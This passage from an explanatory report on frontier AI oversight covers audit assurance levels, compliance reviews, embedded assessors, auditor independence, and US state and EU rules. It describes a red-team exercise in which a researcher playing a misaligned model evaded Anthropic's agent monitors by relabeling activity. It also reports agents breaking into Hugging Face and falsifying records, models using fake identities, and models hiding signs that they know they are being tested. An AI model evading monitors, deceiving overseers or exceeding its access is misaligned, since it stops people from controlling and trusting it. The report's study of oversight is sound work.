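| How much risk should the public accept? | Can't reach it | This is a judgment about values, not a measurement |

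## What can outside auditors verify about a company?

Outside auditors can check several things about a company that a model test leaves out. For example, no test of GPT-5.6 Sol could have shown whether OpenAI was keeping its internal agents properly isolated in July 2026. To find out, an auditor would have had to examine the company's computers, read its records and talk to its staff.

Outside auditors can check whether a company did what it said it would. If it published a test score, they can rerun some of the tests, and if it promised a review before using a model internally, they can ask for the records. They can also examine how well the company protects its model weights from theft. Some leading developers already hire conventional security auditors, but Brundage and colleagues report that outside checks on weight protection are much less developed.

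Auditors can also find out how a company makes decisions, including who has the power to delay a launch, what evidence those people saw and whether anyone overruled them. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment that had explicitly examined a frontier company's safety culture, which includes whether staff routinely cut corners.

Their proposal covers the whole company because one model is often a poor guide to the rest. A developer may be running several models, including unreleased ones and versions with different safeguards for particular customers. Auditors would also compare the computing power a company has with the work it says it has done. If they can't account for a large share of the computing power, the company may keep poor records, or it may have trained a model that it hasn't disclosed.

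### Four levels of assurance

Some audits last a few weeks and rely on a model and a handful of documents, while others could involve years of unrestricted access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an audit's findings. Cost estimates for these audits are very loose.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they could catch | What they could miss |
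|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Any difference between the paperwork and what staff do |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the internal workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs |
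| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus the hardware and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

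The level measures the auditors' confidence. They could reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before it used Mythos Preview widely inside the company. At AAL-1, auditors would mostly have to accept Anthropic's account of that review. At AAL-2, they could read the decision records, interview the reviewers and repeat some of the tests the reviewers relied on. At AAL-3, they could watch the next review as it happened. At AAL-4, they would allow for the possibility that the company was staging the review, and would search the hardware and logs for an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues think that verifying an agreement between the United States and China might require AAL-4.

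They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels might follow in 2027 if investment began quickly.

This timetable makes a check before release difficult. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, whereas an AAL-2 audit takes months. A regulator that wanted moderate assurance before every launch would need auditors who were already at work when the developer finished the model. It could settle for AAL-1, but it would then rely heavily on the company's own statements, and a dishonest company could probably pass. Money is also a constraint, since the American testing center's $10 million budget would pay for only a few AAL-3 audits a year, even if the center did nothing else.

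### Checking a company against its own promises

In a compliance review, which is narrower, an outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. As of May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how one could work.

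Frameworks are often abstract, so someone first has to turn each promise into specific things to check. Suppose a company promises that its safety case, a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, will stay accurate after release. It might support that promise with five measures, including naming two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random sample of these measures and reports any that are missing.

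A company could have all five in place and still have a safety case that was wrong. If the safety case depended on a badly designed test, the quarterly reviews and meetings would help only if somebody noticed the mistake. A compliance review doesn't assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risk. Homewood and colleagues therefore treat that question, which they call adequacy, separately from compliance.

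A reviewer who sees only a company's organization charts and board minutes can work out who is responsible for what, but not whether anyone follows the rules. Approval emails, interviews and system logs are better evidence. Staff may still withhold information because they fear retaliation or because a successful launch would make them richer. Few auditing firms have every skill the work requires. The big accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about frontier AI, and evaluators such as METR have the opposite problem. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing them.

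Vague promises are harder to verify. Anthropic's 2025 framework said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before deciding whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. A reviewer could never find that Anthropic had broken this promise, because the company would comply whether or not it asked anyone.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company could therefore pass a review of its compliance with its own framework even if that framework left out most of what a nuclear operator would have to include.

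Companies scored worst in some of the areas a regulator would care about most. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several measured their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

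These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best practice from each of its competitors would have scored 54%, so the median company could have scored much higher without inventing anything.

The largest AI companies have since weakened key safety commitments, according to a July report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

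If nobody else sets a minimum standard, compliance reviews could give companies another reason to promise less, because specific promises give reviewers more chances to find a violation. Laws that punish companies for departing from their own frameworks create a similar incentive.

### Assessors inside the company

Another approach is an embedded assessment, Charnock and colleagues' term for giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Bank examiners and meat inspectors already work on site.

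In the first trial, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the software that monitors its AI agents for misbehavior. The software covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and changing a single setting relabeled an agent's activity so that it was no longer monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. A tester who could only send requests to the model would almost certainly have missed it.

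According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher, playing a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. This is reassuring only as long as models reveal their plans in reasoning that monitors can read, and Charnock and colleagues warn that training errors can make models less open about their reasoning.

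The visit came during a wider pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside their companies. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but without such a statement they couldn't tell whether a company had cut a trade secret or a bad result.

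The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and testing its claims by different methods. METR has done both at Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged part of an Anthropic risk report, using public evidence and an unpublished company document. Such a reviewer can find weak arguments but may not notice evidence that the company left out. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitors was in a stronger position, because the attacks tested the monitors without relying on Anthropic's opinion of them.

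Auditors who work on site at a company don't necessarily get deep access. During their Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research couldn't question the model involved or directly access data on the company's infrastructure. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be present at the company continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The assessors would examine how the company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models stay aligned during and after training. Models can change a good deal during training. In one part of OpenAI's training of o3, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model may also learn to stop writing such things,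 and someone who tests only the finished version could then miss the problem.

A company's own tests can also miss problems. Anthropic's automated checks did not detect severe misalignment in a model called "Hacker-Opus," even though the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders with early access could try tests the company hadn't thought of.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised such evaluators employee-like access. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backs a House bill that would require embedded evaluators. While access is voluntary, a company that dislikes the findings can restrict or end it.

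### Deep access and the risk of theft

Each person given access to a model is another person a thief could bribe or hack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates these risks for RUSI, a British defense think tank. The ratings followed workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, and Google supported the project. The table shows some of the ratings for hosted models, with a dash where the paper gives none.

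| What the outsider can reach | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Its internal workings, read only | High | Medium | – | High |
| Its internal workings, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |
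| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues say they could change with the circumstances. Still, they show why auditors and security teams disagree. Auditors can do an AAL-1 audit with little more than the access in the table's first row, whereas at AAL-3 they would want nearly everything in the table. The ability to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access overall, but testers may need it to find out whether further training would reveal a hidden ability. Even test results are sensitive, because an attacker can use them to find weaknesses in a model's defenses.

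Sharing a model with outsiders can lead to leaks. In 2023, Meta shared a language model called LLaMA with approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The Council on Foreign Relations expects that a single organization with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

Embedded assessment removes part of the conflict. Charnock and colleagues note that remote testers need login details that a hacker could steal, while testers on site can use company laptops in locked rooms and take no data away. They may overhear things they shouldn't, but a company can keep them away from unrelated work and make them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised. With a strict enough rule, an assessor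 might be less of a risk than an employee who can go straight to a competitor.

But these precautions can interfere with the audit. A company that supplies the laptop and records every file an assessor opens can see what the assessor is looking for. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments in which the company can't watch the tests, since it could otherwise train its models to pass them. Anthropic and AISI have tried secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

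### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage investments paid credit-rating agencies to rate them. An agency that was too strict could lose the business to a competitor. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many investments that later collapsed, and investors who had trusted those ratings lost large sums. The Council on Foreign Relations considers this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

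The pressure could be worse in AI because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a firm's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, all paying the same amount, would need seven clients to stay below 15% and more than ten to stay below 10%. It could take other work to rely less on these clients, but consulting for the same companies would create a new conflict of interest.

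Refusing fees only partly solves the problem, because an evaluator still needs companies to invite it back. A similar worry affected METR's report on OpenAI, even though METR took no fee. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements.

Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to fund audits: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't pick one because there is little evidence about which works best. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an auditor is too lenient. But an insurer cares only about losses it would have to cover, and no policy is likely to cover most of the cost of a pandemic.

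Changing who pays the auditor also achieves little if the company still chooses the auditor. Under a levy, a developer could still pick the most lenient one, and auditors would know it. A regulator could instead assign auditors, or require standard contracts so that companies couldn't look for auditors offering easier terms. The scarcity of experts makes either reform harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and many experts in the field own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

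Someone also has to check the auditors. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could take away an auditor's accreditation, and some current proposals would have government license the auditors. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes barring industry funding for whoever defines "safe" and "tested," but letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. This seems sensible, because a company gains much more from influencing the standard than from paying for the equipment.

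### When an audit finds a problem

An audit may not change what a company does, even if the auditor is independent and has good access. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Bogen wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems testers find, and a way to report failed safety checks to the people outside the company who need to know. Bogen warned that evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" if responsibilities aren't clear.

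Companies will fix some problems without being required to. Anthropic had good reason to repair the monitoring flaw that METR found, since the monitoring protects Anthropic itself. It is much less certain that a company will act on a finding when doing so would delay a profitable launch. In the most demanding kind of review that Homewood and colleagues describe, a failure holds up certain actions until the company complies in key areas, while in the least demanding kind it delays nothing. That distinction is reasonable, because a missed meeting shouldn't stop a release but poor protection of the model's weights might have to.

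Contracts can also weaken a finding before anyone outside learns of it. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, which would be most tempting when the results were bad. They recommend that evaluators keep control of the text and that the company be allowed to remove only sensitive information. Serious concerns would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and eventually to a government body if nobody inside the company dealt with them. The obvious candidates for that body today are the American testing center and AISI, but neither could order the company to act on the concerns.

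## What do the laws in force require before release?

Developers can ignore advice from a government testing center. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that cover frontier models, but none requires a developer to get approval before a release.

Only two of the four laws applied in early December 2026. The EU's duties for the largest general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. That law takes effect the same day as New York's, but its most demanding rules do not apply until 2028.

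### The state template

The three state laws follow California's template. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts such a training run. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

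Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and release reports.

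A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, protects unreleased weights from theft, and reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property.

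Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only give basic information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

The developer has to publish this report "before, or concurrently with," the release, and no official has to read it first. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so it could relax a rule, release a model under the new version and tell the public almost a month later.

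The laws also leave the content of the disclosures largely to the company. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them. For instance, a company has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it could probably comply by explaining that it seldom uses any.

The American Enterprise Institute defends this design, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Still, the laws now let a state penalize a large developer for breaking a promise in its own framework, which used to be voluntary.

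In all three states, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, so a company's own use doesn't count. Anthropic's staff could have started using Mythos Preview on February 24 without the company publishing a report. The company would have had to publish one by April 7, when it offered the model to selected partners, if the model was above the computing threshold. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to it.

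Publishing open weights also counts as deployment, but brings no extra duties, although the developer can't call the weights back.

### A filing rule that resembles a license

New York and Illinois added a rule that looks more like a precondition, and it applies even before a model exists. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

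However, the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, not the model, and no outside body has to make a finding about safety. A company that filed the statement and paid the charges could go ahead with a model that had failed every test. In Illinois, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid charges.

### Which incidents a company must report

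California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require a report within 24 hours.

The narrow definition of an incident matters more than these deadlines. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights as unauthorized access only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a stolen model might be in use for months before a report is due. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model.

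The state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but some of them falsified parts of their records, so a report might have been due in California. OpenAI could reasonably have argued, however, that the episode didn't show such a risk. Mythos 5's use of fake identities in the AISI test probably wouldn't qualify, because the model deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic.

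### Penalties and enforcement in the states

California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and it is trivial for the leading developers. Bad publicity or a lost government contract would probably worry them more.

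A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish release reports and report incidents, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws until 2027. California's first official summaries are due on January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services has to produce anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general has to do the same for whistleblower reports.

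### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models and gives its regulator more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk" (Kumar and Manning 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The European Commission can also add smaller models that it considers equally significant.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which may be long before release. Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The developer doesn't need permission to sell the model.

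The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, 200 times the highest penalty for a single violation in New York. The Act scheduled these fines to begin on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began, and gave developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

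The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
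|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, or chosen by the Commission |
| Duties by release | Publish a report | Publish a report; have a company statement on file | Publish a report; have a company statement on file | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce risks |
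| Must an outsider check? | No | No | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance | No, but the Commission may evaluate the model |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can an official stop a release on safety grounds? | No | No | No | No approval step, but the Commission can seek a restriction or withdrawal |

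### Trust but verify

The slogan for California's approach, "trust but verify," comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53. They describe a problem much like the Collingridge dilemma, which SB 53 is meant to ease by producing evidence about the risks. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies are then supposed to check what the companies say.

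So far the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but SB 53 gives it no express power to inspect a company, test a model or demand the records behind a summary. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, which would help in a lawsuit, but the attorney general would first need a reason to bring one.

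Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also say the state must decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

The access and staff an agency needs depend on the claim it is checking. To confirm that a company reviewed a model's risks before release, officials would need at least the access of a level-two audit (AAL-2). To check a published test score, they would need the model itself and people who could repeat the test. A claim that there were no incidents is harder to check, because someone would have to search the company's internal logs for incidents that its staff had missed or left out.

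All of this takes money and skilled staff. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, but California's SB 53 has no such charge. California also has to compete for experts with the companies it oversees. One contributor to the Carnegie guide now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

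Illinois has gone furthest toward verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may forbid note-taking or insist that the auditor read them on site. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The Senate's text appears to allow redactions even when state officials ask to see the report.

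The audit checks compliance, not whether the framework is adequate. Because it is annual, a company could release several models between audits, and the auditor would usually examine decisions about models customers already had.

An earlier version of SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered in 2025, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not include that requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, said it "does a little, not enough." His administration now recommends compulsory independent testing and an emergency shutdown power, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

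### Models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. This weakens the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, because a model can be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under any of them.

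How many Claude models this exempts depends on whether Anthropic's figure counts everything the laws count. The states add up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training with rewards) or other material changes. A model can start below the line and cross it later, as these invented examples show:

| Model | Original training | Later training | Total | Above the states' line? | Above the EU's line? |
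|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| B, built from the same base | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| C, a small new model | 4 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | No | No |

If developer C had trained its small model on answers from model B, the small model might have much of B's ability. The state definitions don't mention the computation that went into B, so C would probably still be exempt.

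A company that has trained even one model above the line, or begun to, remains a frontier developer. But the framework, release reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risks all concern its "frontier models," so they would not cover a Claude model below the line. California's whistleblower protections, however, cover catastrophic danger from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size, so an employee who warned the attorney general about a smaller Claude model would still be protected.

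Anthropic may well keep publishing safety information about all its models, as it did before SB 53, but the state couldn't penalize it if it stopped doing so for the smaller ones. None of the three laws would apply to a company with no model above the threshold. A model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations would still be well above Europe's threshold.

The problem is likely to get worse. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and using less than the EU's threshold after about 15 months. The estimate is rough, but even a much slower rate would make a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

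Developers are building more large models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would exempt many ordinary models but also more of the efficient and dangerous ones, while lowering it would cover more of both.

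California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature would have to make any changes. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training computation have typically been too high, and outsiders currently often can't tell which Claude models the law covers.

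*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) was written when larger training runs were the main way to improve models, but it already advised regulators to update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, define frontier AI by its capabilities and set no compute threshold. Their definition fits the danger better than a compute threshold does, but a developer may not know until after training whether its model meets it.

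States could fix much of this by using a computation threshold only to identify which companies to regulate. Once a company had trained one model above the threshold, its duties would extend to any of its other models that matched or exceeded that one in dangerous abilities. A company that never trained a model above the threshold still would not be covered, so lawmakers would need a second test, such as how much a company spends on AI research.

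## Who would decide under the proposals for a binding check?

None of the laws in force requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Since June 2026, AI companies, members of Congress and California legislators have proposed stronger checks. Only some of these proposals would let anyone stop a release, and their supporters disagree about whether that power should belong to a government agency, a cabinet secretary, a court or an industry-funded body.

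### The proposals and where they stand

In June, Amodei proposed AI regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Outside testers would have to examine every AI model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of one of those risks, and the law would have to guard against political favoritism.

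The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress would require less. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

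In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that polices American brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be offered in the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported three days after the proposal that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. The plan had not produced a new body by early December.

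OpenAI's blueprint, published on June 2, would require the federal testing center to evaluate the most capable models before release but would leave the release decision to the developer. Khan (2026) goes through the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Countries that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models.

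The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. It is a revised version of the frontier-model rules in their 269-page Great American AI Act, a draft they released for comment on June 4 but never formally introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it has not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, it expires and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

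A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles on October 7 but no bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) adds that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working on a separate bill without her. The Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted a role for "independent judges" of AI safety.

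California may move faster. Its legislators introduced two bills on December 7, the first day of the new session, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1) would strengthen SB 53, and Senate Bill 27 (SB 27) would let the state slow AI research. The state's attorney general sponsors both.

| Proposal | Who would test or check | Who could stop a model, and when | Status in early December 2026 |
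|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's FAA-style plan | A government agency or authorized private bodies | The government, if it finds unacceptable risk | Company proposal, extended in November |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators without a license | A court, if the government shows imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The federal testing center | Nobody | Company proposal |
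| Google DeepMind chief's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The body, once passing its tests becomes compulsory | Personal proposal |
| White House FINRA-style plan | An industry-funded body | Not settled | Under review in July; no body created |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal license | The commerce secretary, on finding imminent catastrophic risk | In House committee since July |
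| Great American AI Act draft | Developers, with outside audits | Relies on fines of up to $1 million a day | Not introduced as a whole |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Developers that don't comply could not release | Not passed |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside testers | Undecided | Principles only |
| California AB 1 | Evaluators assigned by the state | The state's Office of Emergency Services, by emergency order | Introduced December 7 |
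| California SB 27 | Independent verifiers of computing reports | The same office, by limiting research or delaying internal use | Introduced December 7 |
| White House Joint Commitment | Auditors the companies hire | Nobody outside the company | Signed in September; first deadlines December 31 |

### Which models would need a check

Most of these proposals identify models by the computation used to train them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise that threshold but not lower it. This is a serious weakness, because the official would need to lower it as training methods improve, to keep covering models with the same abilities. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), AB 1 would lower California's threshold to 10^25.

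Hassabis would instead use a set of benchmarks, so a small but very capable model would be covered. The standards body would update the benchmarks regularly and apply them to open and closed models from any country. Benchmarks suit a check before release better than one before training, when there is no model to test.

The FRONTIER Act also sets requirements by company size. Anyone who trains a frontier model would have to publish a report with each release and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Only a "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need a licensed verifier.

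The requirements for a framework, an audit and a verifier apply only to companies that meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a company that spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would escape all three. That gap would benefit a company that kept its best models for its own research, which is the behavior a rule on internal use most needs to cover. The government could still issue an emergency order against such a company, but would know less about what the company was doing.

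### A tester that can't block, and a clock that runs out

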